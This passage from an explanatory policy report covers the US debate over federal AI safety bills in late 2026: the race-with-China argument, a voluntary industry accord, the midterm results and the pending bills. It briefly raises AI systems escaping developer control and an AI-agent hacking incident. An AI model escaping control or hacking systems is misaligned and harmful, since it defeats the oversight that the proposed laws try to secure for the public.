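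Companies sometimes support rules that hurt their rivals more than themselves. They may also want a rule that slows everyone in a race they consider dangerous. The executives' statements don't show which motive is stronger. Those statements also matter less to most of these bills than the word "hoax" implies, since a threshold of 50 deaths can make sense to someone who thinks human extinction by AI is impossible.

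Trump also said that the government already had the powers it needed. The suspension of Anthropic's models in June supports this claim, because the government achieved it without a new law. But export controls are meant to restrict transfers to foreigners. They do not require developers to test their models or report losing control of one, and without such reports officials may not know when to act.

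Trump also cites competition with China. He told the UN in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and that the United States was leading by a lot. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, oppose a compulsory US pause without an international agreement. This is a serious objection to the ban, because a long US pause would give Chinese developers time to catch up and would not stop them from building the same system. The sponsors would have the new department seek agreements to ban superintelligence worldwide, but the domestic pause would start first.

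The race argument is much weaker against incident reports, outside evaluation or a 90-day suspension of one model. If the American lead is as large as Trump says, the country can adopt these measures and stay ahead. The argument also assumes that the winner will control what it builds. An American win would not protect Americans from a superintelligent system that escaped its developer's control.

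The administration's alternative is a voluntary accord, which Trump signed in September with Altman, Amodei, Musk and the heads of Google, Meta and Nvidia, according to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). It relies largely on measures such as internal and external audits, and Trump has encouraged "self-policing". An accord can start sooner than a statute and is easier to change, but nobody can fine a company for ignoring it. It might still affect lawsuits, because a jury could treat a promised audit as part of reasonable care.

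House Speaker Mike Johnson said on 13 September that Congress could not rush AI legislation. The House had one week left before its election break.

### After the midterm elections

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026. Lau and colleagues report majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. That is enough to choose the committee chairs but not to make law alone. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats would need four Republicans. To override a Trump veto, which takes two thirds of each chamber, they would need 11 Republicans in the Senate and about 31 in the House.

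An exit poll found that 56% of voters considered AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring. The question did not separate worries about AI from worries about electricity bills and local construction. Voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures restricting data centres. In a September survey by the Associated Press and NORC, 64% of Americans said AI was developing "too fast". These results show that voters want some action, but not how many fear extinction or which bills they would support.

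Scott Wiener, the new House member who wrote California's SB 1047 and SB 53, wants independently verified federal safety standards. Abdul El-Sayed, newly elected to the Senate from Michigan, wants to ban superintelligence and recursive self-improvement. Other legislators are returning to liability. Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy have proposed the AI Agent Accountability Act, and Trahan the CLAIM Act, which would let people sue developers and operators of AI agents over hacking incidents. These bills would cover failures like the one at Hugging Face, so they are closer to Weil's near-miss cases than any of the five safety designs are. However, neither is reported to include a charge for the catastrophe that did not happen. Both are narrower than the AI LEAD Act, which covers AI products in general.

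The Associated Press found no clear consensus in early December on which ideas could make it into a final law. Legislators still disagreed about preemption and whether to create a new Senate committee for AI. Nat Purser, whose institute supports mandatory audits for frontier developers, saw "real dealmaking potential in the next Congress" because the public was more engaged and state laws were putting pressure on Washington.

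The Hawley-Blumenthal bill, FRONTIER and the Sanders-Casar ban have been formally introduced, but they will lapse if the current Congress does not pass them before it ends in January 2027. Their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The Senate's duty-of-care proposal, Trahan's redraft and AEGIS are only drafts, and their terms could change before a vote.
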